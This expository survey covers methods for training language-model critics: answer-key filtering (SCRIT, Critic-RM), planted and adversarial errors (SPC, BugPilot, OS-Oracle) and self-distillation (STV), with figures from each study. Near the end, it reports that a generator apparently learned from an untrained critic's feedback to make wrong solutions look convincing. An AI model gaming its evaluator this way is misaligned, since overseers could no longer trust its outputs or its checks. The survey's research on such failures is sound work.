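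These figures also suggest that correcting solutions and locating errors improve at different rates. The first 10,000 examples brought about 70 percent of the total gain in correction accuracy but only a third of the gain in F1. Model size also makes more difference to locating errors. Among models trained with SCRIT, F1 rose from 12.5 at 1.5 billion parameters to 29.9 at 7 billion and 45.1 at 72 billion, while correction accuracy rose from 41.7 to 51.2 and 58.3 percent. The researchers also give scores before training for a 32-billion-parameter model, which went from 53.9 to 56.5 percent in correction accuracy and from 35.8 to 41.5 in F1.

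Tang's team also varied the training data, each time using 10,000 examples and changing one feature. When they did not validate the corrections, correction accuracy fell from 56.8 to 56.0 percent and F1 fell from 40.2 to 37.2. The untrained model had an F1 of 37.8, so fine-tuning on unvalidated critiques did not improve the model's ability to locate errors, even though it had seen a correct solution while writing them. Using problems from only two sources lowered both measures by 1.4 points. Prioritizing easier problems raised F1 to 42.3, and prioritizing harder ones lowered it to 38.1, perhaps because the model's critiques of easy problems are more often right. Many of the other differences were below one point and could easily be due to chance.

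The method also works for science. Training on only 10,000 critiques of solutions to science problems raised the model's correction accuracy on mixed science solutions from 52.8 to 67.4 percent, compared with 61.4 percent after training on the mathematics data. The science-trained critic also improved slightly at mathematics, from 60.2 to 61.8 percent.

The researchers then repeated the cycle, using the trained critic to write and validate critiques for the next round. Both measures rose in each of three rounds. A better critic can evidently write somewhat better training data for the next one, but three rounds are too few to tell where the improvement would stop.

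### Cheaper critiques from a smaller model

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, use a similar comparison in a method called Mirror-Critique. They first use reinforcement learning to train a model to solve mathematics problems, and save the solutions it writes during training. This gives them a large supply of natural mistakes with little extra work. A small general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is then given the problem, the true solution and one of the saved solutions. The researchers instruct it to explain step by step why the saved solution is right or wrong, without mentioning that it was given the correct answer, and to end with "True" or "False". They keep a critique if this verdict agrees with the answer key.

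One problem asks how many games 16 football teams must play so that, among any three teams, at least two have met. A saved solution gave 65. The critique marks the translation of the problem into a graph as correct but the final count as wrong, and includes the correct calculation, 120 − 64 = 56. This gives a reason for rejecting the answer, which comparing it with the key would not have done.

Not all of the critiques are this good. The researchers had people check 30 critiques from each of their two datasets, and the checkers judged 80.0 percent accurate in one and 76.7 percent in the other. Every critique in the samples had the right verdict, and the model that wrote it had seen the true solution, yet more than a fifth were wrong about something else. The samples are small, so the true rate of bad critiques could well be 10 percent or 35 percent.

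Fine-tuning on these critiques had little effect on accuracy. Yang and colleagues used the resulting critic to help choose among 16 solutions to each problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, the chosen answer was right 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for majority voting, which takes the most common answer. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the figures were 62.2 and 61.8 percent. The critic was more useful for deciding when not to answer. On a scale that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, it scored 30.2 with the larger solver, compared with 23.6 for majority voting, which could not abstain. Accuracy clearly improved only after further training with reinforcement learning.

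Some recent work uses no quality filter. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt a programming task, look at feedback such as test results, and explain what went right or wrong. They then fine-tune the model on the explanation alone. After 20 updates, the share of problems Qwen3.5-4B solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 44.2 to 49.2 percent. Reinforcement learning reached 48.0 percent after 40 updates.

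Light and colleagues measured how well the model solves problems but did not test whether its explanations were correct. Explanations with many mistakes might still draw a solver's attention to the right parts of a task. A critic's explanations have to be correct, so SCRIT's poor results without validation are more relevant to training critics.

### Using the answer only as a filter

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Critique Fine-Tuning for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. The model being trained solves a problem, then criticises its own solution without seeing the known answer. The answer is used afterwards to filter the critiques, and only those that confirm a correct solution, or identify a mistake and arrive at the correct answer, go into the training data. Wang's team added this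 filter because, they note, an earlier attempt to train on self-generated critiques had brought no gain because the critiques were too noisy.

The datasets are tiny compared with SCRIT's. The best mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model contained 1,000 critiques that corrected a wrong solution and 500 that confirmed a correct one. Training on it raised the model's average pass@1 over three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions from 58.5 to 61.7 percent. Fine-tuning the original model on the same number of its own correct solutions raised the average to 59.1 percent, so critiques were the better training material, though not by much. With critique training, a 14-billion-parameter model's average rose from 68.1 to 69.8 percent, and two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained half a point or less.

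Pass@1 measures problem solving, so these results don't show that the model became a better critic. Wang and colleagues tested that more directly by having the 7-billion-parameter model criticise and correct another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The other model had solved seven (23.3 percent). Before fine-tuning, the critic fixed one wrong answer and spoiled two right ones, leaving six correct. After fine-tuning, it fixed four and spoiled one, leaving ten correct. A critic trained on critiques by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, fixed six and spoiled one, leaving twelve correct.

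With so few problems, a difference of two or three answers could be luck. When the fine-tuned model solved the AIME problems itself, it was right 60.2 percent of the time, or on about 18 of the 30. It would therefore have done much better by ignoring the other model's answers. Either the flawed answers misled it, or it had not learned to use its own ability when criticising another model's work.

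A filter can also use human preferences between two answers instead of a known answer. Such preferences are available for requests that have no single right answer. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a method called Critic-RM. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer and gives a score from 1 to 10 with each critique. The pair stays in the training data only if the answer that people preferred has the higher average score.

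Yu's team then use the same model to improve the critiques that remain. In one version it rates them and keeps the best two for each answer, and in the other it writes summaries of all ten, so that isolated mistakes have less influence. The model trains first on writing critiques, then increasingly on predicting a numerical reward from the answer and the critique, so it becomes both a critic and a reward model.

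RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The version of Critic-RM that ranks critiques scored 90.5 percent, the version that summarises them scored 89.6, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences scored 86.4. Training also improved the critiques. On CriticBench, the F1 for verdicts rose from 80.75 for the untrained model to about 88 for both versions of Critic-RM. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revised answers using the critiques, its accuracy rose from 66.96 percent with the untrained model's critiques to about 74 percent with Critic-RM's. Performance dropped when Yu and colleagues left out the filtering, especially on the hardest conversations.

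### How many lucky critiques a filter keeps

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 flawed solutions. It finds the flaw in 300 of them and guesses at random on the other 700, rejecting 350 and approving 350. A filter that compares verdicts with the answer key removes the 350 wrong approvals and keeps 650 critiques. Of these, 350, or 54 percent, are lucky guesses.

Now suppose the developer also requires the correction to be right. The critic gets it right 90 percent of the time when it has found the flaw and 20 percent of the time when it hasn't. The filter now keeps 270 sound critiques and 70 lucky ones, so the lucky share falls to 21 percent. It also discards 30 critiques that found the flaw.

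More generally, let *p* be the chance that the critic finds the flaw and *r* the chance that it rejects the solution anyway when it hasn't. Let *a* and *b* be the chances of a correct correction in those two cases. The lucky share of the kept critiques is

(1 − *p*)*rb* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*rb*).

*a* and *b* are both 1 for a filter that checks only the verdict. Filters work less well when the critic is weaker. If harder problems reduce *p* from 30 percent to 10 percent, the lucky share rises to 82 percent with the verdict filter and 50 percent with the added check.

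Checking corrections helps little if *b* is large. A model that is good at solving problems can write an irrelevant critique, solve the problem again from scratch and pass. If *b* were 60 percent in the example instead of 20, the lucky share would be 44 percent, not much lower than with the verdict filter. *b* could be large in Self-Critique Fine-Tuning, since the larger models Wang's team trained could solve more than half of the AIME 2024 problems by themselves.

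Neither check helps much when the solution is sound. A critic that approves a sound solution without reading it gives the right verdict and has nothing to correct. Training on many such approvals could therefore reinforce this habit. The ablations fit this explanation. SCRIT's F1 was 38.1 when three quarters of its training solutions were sound and 41.0 when three quarters were flawed. Wang's team likewise got their best result with twice as many repairs as confirmations, although the differences between their mixtures were small.

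Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, estimated how often models choose the right answer by luck. They had generative reward models compare two answers, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the models' reasons against critiques written by people. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed in 26.1 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On ordinary mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare, although the ProcessBench experts had found them common on olympiad problems. A correction is harder to guess than a verdict because there are many ways to get a number wrong.

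Training on verdicts may also make the explanations worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, reports that when generative reward models train only on choosing the right answer, the reasons they give agree less and less with people's reasons.

Asking a model which critiques are good, as Critic-RM does when it ranks them, may not reliably remove the lucky ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this approach on 49 critiques that they had labelled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73 percent correctly when it assessed them directly, and GPT-5 mini 49 percent. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human critique, the figures were 92 and 86 percent. The sample is very small, but the gap is wide. Filtering explanations reliably seems to require a good explanation to compare them with, which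 developers without a stronger supervisor don't have.

### Whether this counts as doing without supervision

SCRIT needs an answer for every problem, and the critic can't supply those answers by itself, so Tang and colleagues' description of it as improving "without any external supervision" is wrong if taken literally. Their problem set contained unreliable solutions, so they had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model with access to computational tools, solve the problems again. A separate mathematics reward model scored the results, and the researchers accepted the answers that scored high enough.

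Two specialist models therefore helped to decide which solutions counted as correct. The accepted answers were right about 75 percent of the time on standard benchmarks and about 85 percent in a human check of 100 problems, so the training data must have included some wrong references and some correct solutions labeled as flawed. SCRIT worked despite this, which suggests that the method can tolerate a good deal of error in the accepted answers, though more accurate answers might have produced a better critic.

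The solutions also came from outside. Seven models wrote them, including two large general-purpose models, Mistral-Large-Instruct and DeepSeek-V2-Chat. Tang's team reply that these models only supplied material to critique, and that no person or other model wrote or graded the critiques. They add that it hardly matters whose solutions the critic reviews. When all the solutions came from a single model, correction accuracy was between 55.9 and 56.5 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the full mixture. Solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters worked about as well as those from the largest model.

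The reply holds for critiques, since the model writes and grades them itself. The ablation is less convincing about the references. Each of the seven models wrote only one solution to each problem, so the reference for a flawed solution always came from a different model. Restricting the source of the reviewed solutions left the references as varied as before. The experiment shows that the mistakes can come from almost any source, but it does not test whether the critic could have learned as much with its own correct solutions as references.

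Self-Critique Fine-Tuning comes closer to meeting that test, because one model writes all the solutions and critiques, and only the answer key comes from outside. But the models it used had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Critic-RM needs no other model's critiques, but it relies on many human judgments about which answers are better.

The most useful way to compare the methods is by what a developer with the world's best model would still need. SCRIT needs problems with known answers that the model solves at least occasionally, so that it can produce its own reference solutions. Critic-RM needs people who can still tell a better answer from a worse one. Self-Critique Fine-Tuning cannot use problems that the model never solves, since no critique of them would pass the filter. SCRIT could use them if someone supplied a full solution, but the pass rate of 27.1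 percent on olympiad problems suggests that even a model given a correct solution often fails to write a critique worth keeping.

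## Training critics on errors made on purpose

A developer can create training examples for a critic by taking a correct solution and introducing an error into one step. The developer then knows where the error is, so no separate labeling is needed, whereas an answer key may show only that a solution is wrong. One correct solution can also be used to make many flawed ones. OpenAI's contractors inserted errors by hand for CriticGPT, and developers have since used programs and language models to insert them. Some critics have improved a good deal with this training, while other models have learned to catch planted errors but few others.

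### Four ways to make a flawed answer

The simplest method is rule-based corruption, in which a program alters a correct step according to a fixed rule. In the coat problem, it might replace 220 with 230. This takes almost no compute, but someone has to decide which mistakes to imitate.

A developer can also tell a language model to insert a bug. The model can insert reasoning mistakes that no simple rule would produce, though in practice its mistakes are often obvious. After training on errors inserted this way, SCRIT's critic was worse at correcting solutions than the untrained model.

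Another method is to have a model answer a slightly altered question. Suppose the new question says that the shop raises the price by 10 percent, then takes off 10 percent of the original price. The right answer to this question is 200 euros. When the model's solution is paired with the original question, it contains the mistake in step 2, and it reads naturally because the model was trying to answer correctly.

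The most elaborate method trains a second model to produce errors that the critic misses. The errors should get harder to catch as the critic improves, because the second model is rewarded only when the critic misses one.

With any of these methods, the label can be wrong. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers look for errors planted in scientific papers. The researchers checked 40 of these by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. The label also gives only the location of the error, so a person or a model still has to write the explanation.

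### A test with multiplication and Sudoku

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, borrowed the idea of planting errors from research on self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on perfect driving can drift out of its lane because its training included no examples of recovering. Engineers reduced the problem by randomly shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the model to steer back to the centre. Wu's team wanted to know whether language models could learn to recover from reasoning mistakes in a similar way, without reinforcement learning.

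One task was to multiply two four-digit numbers step by step. The other was to complete a four-by-four Sudoku grid, always filling a cell that had only one possible number. The researchers trained models on correct multiplications, studied the mistakes these models made and wrote a program to imitate those mistakes. The program could add or drop a carry, change a digit or two, or shift a result by a small amount. For Sudoku, half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and the other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers.

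To multiply 1234 by 5678, for example, a model has to add 9872 and 86,380, which makes 96,252. The program writes 106,252 instead. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the correct sum. The researchers masked the wrong sum, so the model could read it but was not trained to write it. Without the mask, the model would have learned to make errors as well as to fix them. One in five training solutions contained one to four planted errors, and the rest were correct.

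Wu's team trained three small models this way, and trained a second copy of each on correct solutions only. They then cut flawed solutions off right after the first error and had the error-trained model continue. In some tests, the program had inserted the error. In others, the error came from the copy trained on correct solutions, as a substitute for the mistakes that the model makes by itself.

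The models recognised planted errors far more often than natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognised 94 percent of planted errors but only 8 percent of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma-3-1B recognised 83 percent of planted errors and 20 percent of natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it recognised all of the planted errors and 78 percent of the natural ones. But it corrected only 40 percent of the natural errors, compared with 99 percent of the planted ones. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

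The training also improved final answers only a little. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama-3.2-1B and did not rise for Gemma.

To check whether the program had planted the wrong kinds of mistakes, Wu and colleagues collected the twins' errors in multiplication and had the program generate 10,000 errors for each of the same steps. The program reproduced the exact wrong step, digit for digit, for 95.3 percent of Qwen's errors, 96.0 percent of Llama's and 99.0 percent of Gemma's. Missing kinds of error therefore could not explain Gemma's fall on multiplication. The steepest fall, Qwen's on Sudoku, could still be due partly to them, because Wu and colleagues measured this coverage only for multiplication.

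The program planted errors at random steps, whereas a model makes its own errors at the steps it finds hard. Qwen's twin solved 92 percent of the multiplication problems, so almost every planted error must have been in a step that Qwen could do correctly. A model trained on such errors can learn to flag any number that differs from the one it would have written. This doesn't help it catch its own errors, because the wrong number is the one it would have written. Wu's team did not test this explanation directly, but they too suggest that a model that repeats a mistake still assigns the highest probability to the wrong step.

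Distribution shift is a mismatch between the examples a model is trained on and those it is given in use. Wu's team conclude that fine-tuning must either match the model's own errors very closely or add much richer information. They think this helps explain why reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own output, succeeds. Their experiment did not include reinforcement learning, though, so it shows only that the fine-tuning they tested fails.

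It is unclear how far the result extends to critics. The experiments used models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on toy tasks, and the models were correcting themselves partway through a solution. A critic that reads another model's work may not be prone to the same mistakes, so it could do quite well by comparing each step with what it would have written. The result is most worrying for a critic that shares the generator's weaknesses, especially a model that reviews its own answers.

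Wu's team also asked language models to insert more realistic errors. The models often labeled their errors as errors, or made errors that nobody would make by accident.

### Planted bugs and real bugs in code

Earlier bug-finding programs had the same problem. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a classifier to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of its training programs contained a randomly planted bug. The classifier was nearly perfect on new programs with planted bugs. Recall, the share of bugs it caught, fell by 56 percent when the researchers replaced the planted bugs with real ones from GitHub. They then added a large amount of correct code, as in a real code base, and precision fell to 3 percent, so 97 of every 100 alarms were false.

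The planted bugs therefore differed from real ones in kind, and they were also far too common, so He and colleagues trained the detector in two phases. The first used about 150,000 planted bugs of each type, and the second used a few hundred real ones among tens of thousands of correct functions. Leaving out either phase or merging the two gave worse results. A large supply of planted errors can evidently give a detector a useful start, provided that a few real ones are available for the second phase.

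Planted bugs are still easier for recent language models to find. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on two versions of each of 42 hardware designs, one with a bug that a language model had really made and one with a single planted change. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out, while a real bug is part of code that a model generated to look right. None of the models had trained on these planted bugs, so the comparison doesn't directly show how training on them affects a critic. It does suggest that developers who test a critic on planted errors will overestimate how well it finds real ones.

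### Answers to a different question

Altering the question has worked better. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Self-Taught Evaluators* to train a judge that compares two answers, gives its reasons and picks the better one. They started with 20,582 requests written by people. Mixtral, an openly available model, answered each request, then wrote a similar but different request and a good answer to that. The first answer should be the better response to the original request, so the researchers could label every pair without asking anyone for a preference.

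The judge then wrote 15 comparisons of each pair. The researchers randomly kept one of those that named the right answer, and dropped the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on these comparisons, used the improved judge to write new ones, and repeated the cycle.

The score on RewardBench rose from 75.4 percent to 83.9 after one round and 88.3 after five. Taking the most common verdict from 32 attempts raised it to 88.7. Running the same procedure on human preferences instead of altered questions gave a score of 87.0.

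They also compared two ways of making the worse answer. A judge trained on answers to altered questions scored 83.8 percent after one round, while one trained on answers that a model had written to be bad scored 80.7 percent. Both used the same requests, so this is fairly direct evidence that real attempts to answer an altered question make better training material than deliberately bad answers to the original.

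The gains varied widely by type of request. On difficult conversations, accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2 percent. On reasoning problems it rose only from 78.5 to 81.0 percent, although all the training requests came from the reasoning category. Perhaps the judge learned mainly to check whether an answer addresses the request, which helps little in finding a faulty step. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people had judged, the judge's agreement with those people rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 percent, but GPT-4 reached only 79.1, so there may have been little room to improve.

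The filter also did little to ensure that the judge's reasoning was sound. A judge guessing at random would name the right answer at least once in 15 attempts for all but about one pair in 33,000. Wang and colleagues measured only verdicts, not explanations, so their scores show that the method can produce a good judge but not whether it can produce a good critic. The judge was also not entirely self-taught, since Mixtral wrote all the answers and the first round's comparisons.

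### Corrupting actions on a screen

Rule-based corruption has worked for critics of computer-using agents, models that operate a computer or phone by clicking and typing. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to judge an agent's next action before the agent carries it out, based on the task, the previous actions and the current screen. Recordings of people using computers contain few wrong actions, and the wrong action in a failed attempt is hard to identify, so the researchers corrupted correct actions to create wrong ones.

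They began by listing four ways in which agents commonly fail, then wrote rules to reproduce each one:

- An agent fails to notice a small change on the screen. The rules make it type before it has clicked on the text box, repeat a click, or keep scrolling at the end of a page.
- An agent lands on an unexpected screen and carries on. The rules insert a screen from another recording and treat every action except going back as wrong.
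- An agent misjudges when the task is over. The rules stop an unfinished task or add actions to a finished one.
- An agent clicks on the wrong thing. The rules move the click to another button or field on the same screen.

To compare planted errors with errors labelled by GPT-4o, the researchers trained two critics on 50,000 correct actions each. They also trained one on 50,000 corrupted actions and the other on 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had labelled as wrong. The test set was 738 actions proposed by another model and judged by human experts, so its errors were natural. The critic trained on corrupted actions was right 60.0 percent of the time, and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels was right 55.4 percent of the time. The untrained model scored 58.3 percent.

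Training on GPT-4o's labels therefore seems to have made the critic worse, probably because many of the labels were wrong. The advantage of corruption over no training is much less certain, since the difference of 1.8 percentage points is only 13 of the 738 actions. Training on the full set of about 310,000 examples raised the score to 63.1 percent, and a stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 68.0 percent.

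This method still depends on a stronger supervisor, because GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the training data after the researchers had told it what was wrong with each action. The rules provided only the verdict and the type of error, which a stronger model had proved bad at identifying.

### Bugs that nobody meant to write

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked whether it matters that a planted bug is deliberate. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to existing code bases and told it either to introduce a subtle bug or to add a new feature while keeping everything else working. They kept both kinds of change if an existing test then failed, but the bugs introduced while adding features were accidental.

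The deliberate bugs mostly fell into a few categories and usually affected one file. The accidental bugs were more varied and involved changes to 4.2 files on average. They were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6 percent of the deliberate bugs and 41.4 percent of the accidental ones.

The researchers then trained the model Qwen3-32B to fix bugs by imitating Claude's successful repairs. They trained it first on 5,621 repairs, then on about 1,200 more from a single source. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the model solved, averaged over three runs.

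| Source of the additional bugs | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No additional bugs | 49.9 |
| Deliberate bugs by Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9 |
| Rule-based changes and rewritten code (SWE-smith) | 50.5 |
| Reversed human edits (R2E-Gym) | 50.7 |
| Accidental bugs by Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.9 |

Training on deliberate bugs did not raise the score, while training on accidental ones raised it by 2 points, or about 10 of the 500 problems. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1 to 40.4 percent. The benefit is therefore small and not very consistent. The accidental bugs were also harder, so their difficulty could explain the benefit instead.

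BugPilot trains models to fix bugs by having them copy a stronger model, so it is only indirect evidence about critics. Accidental bugs would be harder for a critic's developer to locate than errors planted by a program, where the exact line is known. When an agent breaks a test while adding a feature, the developer knows only that the fault is somewhere in a change about ten times as long as a typical change that introduces a bug on purpose. Sonwane and colleagues also point out that the supply of accidental bugs will run out if models stop making them.

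### A generator that tries to fool the critic

Training a critic against an opponent is one way to keep planted errors difficult without losing their labels. In *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other. One, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one. The other, the critic, reads the solution up to that point and critiques the latest step.

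Neither copy could play well without help, so the researchers first trained both with supervised fine-tuning. For the generator, they took pairs of correct and incorrect steps from the human-labelled PRM800K collection and had GPT-4 describe how one could turn into the other. For the critic, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 criticised steps from the same collection, and GPT-4 condensed its long critiques. The researchers then used the human labels to filter the results, which left about 21,800 critiques.

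A round of the game then has four parts:

1. Several models solve mathematics problems, and the researchers pick a correct step at random.
2. The generator chooses a type of error and rewrites the step.
3. The model that wrote the solution tries to finish it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step counts as an error only if at least 75 percent of the first attempts succeed and none of the second do.
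4. The critic judges the altered step. If it notices the error, it earns +1 and the generator −1. If it does not, the rewards are reversed.

The third part replaces a human judge and favours errors that the solver fails to notice and repair, which may make them more like the errors the solver makes itself. When Chen's team trained the generator without penalising altered steps that failed this check, the share of its steps that passed fell from 21.5 percent before any reinforcement learning to 12.1 percent.

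The critic also sees correct steps, so it cannot win by rejecting everything. The two rounds of reinforcement learning are offline, meaning the models play many games first and then learn from the stored results.

The researchers tested the critic on individual steps from ProcessBench, half of them wrong, so the results are not comparable with the usual F1 scores. The original model was right 62.8 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 70.8 percent, the first round of the game to 76.8 and the second to 77.7. More than half of the gain came from the fine-tuning, which relied on human labels and stronger models. But the game raised the critic's score above the 75.2 percent of the model that had written its first critiques. Unlike the models in the multiplication and Sudoku tests, this critic learned something from planted errors that helped it with natural ones.

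The game worked only when the generator and critic were well matched. After the first round, the generator fooled the new critic just 13.2 percent of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8 to 72.0 percent. Chen and colleagues then had the improved generator play the original critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time. Training the original critic on the games from both rounds gave a better result.

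SPC is meant to remove the need for people to label steps. The critic it starts with depends on human labels and GPT-4, so although SPC needs no further labels, it still relies on stronger supervisors.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a similar approach to train a step scorer, or process reward model, instead of a critic. The method starts without human labels for individual steps but needs full reference solutions. A program decides whether each altered step is wrong by comparing it with the reference, including its numbers and the order of its operations. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the scorer misses, 0 for one that it catches and −1 if the step is still correct. Both models learn by reinforcement learning throughout, which the researchers acknowledge takes more compute than training on a fixed set of errors.

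The generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a plain average instead of the required weighted one. Making the generator larger helped the scorer more than making the scorer itself larger, perhaps because a larger generator produces a wider range of mistakes.

The scorer still repeatedly missed errors in which a theorem was used where its conditions do not hold. In one case, it accepted a test for alternating series applied to a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to produce such errors, so the scorer never learned to look for them.

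### Matching the errors that the critic will meet

Planted errors seem to work when they resemble the errors the critic will encounter in type, location and frequency. OS-Oracle based its rules on a study of actual agent failures, and a model given an altered question writes a flawed answer the same way it writes a good one.

A generator trained against the critic may not produce realistic errors, because it is rewarded for fooling the critic, even with errors that no model would otherwise make. Chen's team limited this risk by starting from errors that models had really made and by penalising the generator for moving too far from its starting point.

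Realistic errors tend to have poorer labels, as BugPilot's accidental bugs do. Planted errors are therefore most useful where natural ones are scarce or hard to locate, as they were for screen actions. If a model already makes plenty of mistakes, on-policy training avoids the mismatch between planted and natural errors, but the developer needs another way to find out what is wrong with each answer.

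## Learning from a better-informed copy of the same model

On-policy self-distillation can train a model to critique answers by using two copies of it, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the problem and the answer under review, as it will in use. The teacher also sees a reference solution. The student writes a critique, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that critique, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

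*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) used the method to train solvers (models that work out mathematics problems), so the student wrote solutions instead of critiques. In May 2026, Wu and Raghunathan applied it to critics and called the result Self-Trained Verification (STV).

### A target at every token

Suppose the critic begins each critique with its verdict. After reading the flawed coat solution, the student gives "accept" a probability of 80 percent and "reject" 20 percent. The teacher is the same model, but its prompt includes a worked solution ending in 198, so it gives "accept" 10 percent and "reject" 90 percent.

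Wu and Raghunathan measure the disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *p* is the student's distribution, *q* is the teacher's and *m* is the average of the two, then

*D*(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*),

where each sum runs over all possible next tokens. For the coat, *m* is 45 percent for "accept" and 55 percent for "reject". The student's sum is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.55), or 0.258. The teacher's is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55), or 0.293. The divergence is their average, about 0.275 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). It would be zero if the two copies agreed, and it can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693. If an update lowers the student's probability of "accept" to 60 percent, the divergence falls to 0.148.

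The same comparison takes place at every later token. If the student has written "reject, because step", the teacher will put most of its probability on "2", and the student learns from that as well. Written out token by token, the loss is

*L* = E[*D*(*p*(· | *x*, *y*, *h*), *q*(· | *x*, *y*, *r*, *h*))],

where *x* is the problem, *y* is the answer under review, *r* is the reference solution and *h* is the part of the critique that the student has written so far. E is the average over problems, answers and positions in the critique.

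The student gets a full set of target probabilities at each position, not just a score for the whole critique, and the teacher doesn't have to generate any text. But the teacher can only provide targets for what the student writes. A student that opens with "accept" four times out of five trains mostly on critiques that the teacher would rarely have started that way, at least until the targets for the verdict make the student open with "accept" less often.

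Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that two copies with the same weights and the same prompt would agree exactly, so the loss would start at zero. Anything the student learns at first must therefore come from a difference between the teacher's prompt and its own. Several later studies dispute the obvious explanation, which is that this learning comes from the reference solution.

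### Twenty rounds of criticism and revision

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, as both generator and critic. They sorted mathematics problems by how often the generator solved them in 32 attempts. The Hard set contains problems that it solved at least once but less than a fifth of the time, and the Hardest set contains those it never solved. The critic trained on problems of both kinds. They removed test problems that closely resembled training problems, which left about 150 in each test set.

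In the test, the generator writes a solution and the critic accepts or rejects it. If the critic rejects it, the generator revises it using the critic's feedback, and this repeats until the critic accepts or 20 rounds have passed. The researchers ran this loop 32 times for each problem. They also applied the method to SciKnowEval, a set of science questions that they sorted in the same way. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in the end, with a dash where the paper gives no number.

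| System | Hardest mathematics | Hard mathematics | Hardest science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | – | – | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with an untrained critic | – | 20.6 | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with the STV critic | 5.5 | 27.4 | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 2.7 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B alone | – | – | 8.0 | 23.6 |

Wu and Raghunathan report that STV roughly doubled accuracy on hard mathematics, but this can only refer to the Hardest set, because on the Hard set the trained critic raised the share of problems solved by a third. The comparison with larger models is uneven, because Qwen3-32B had no chance to revise its solution, while the smaller model could write up to 21 solutions and 20 critiques.

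The science results are the most striking, but they may be easier to achieve than they look. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its SciKnowEval questions as four-option multiple choice. If Wu and Raghunathan used the same kind, a generator that always picks the same wrong option could switch at random after a rejection and have a one-in-three chance of being right. A critic that reliably tells right answers from wrong ones could then achieve much of the gain without explaining anything.

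Three other ways of training the critic did much worse on mathematics:

- Supervised fine-tuning on critiques that the teacher had written brought no gain.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts helped slightly.
- Reinforcement learning with an added reward from a meta-verifier, a model that grades the critic's feedback, had little effect. Wu and Raghunathan had no access to the meta-verifier from DeepSeekMath-V2, the project whose approach they were testing, so they used GPT-5.2 instead.

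### Better verdicts and better feedback

The untrained critic gave later solutions higher scores even though they were not correct more often. The generator was apparently learning from the feedback how to make wrong solutions look convincing. The STV critic was much less susceptible to this. When both critics accepted the same share of solutions, those the STV critic accepted were correct three to five times as often.

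In Wu and Raghunathan's experiment with truthful verdicts, an untrained critic's feedback helped the generator, and feedback from the STV critic added another 3.2 percentage points on the Hard set. In the ordinary test, where the critic also had to supply the verdicts, training the critic added 6.8 points. Better verdicts therefore probably account for about half of the improvement, although the two effects may not add up exactly.

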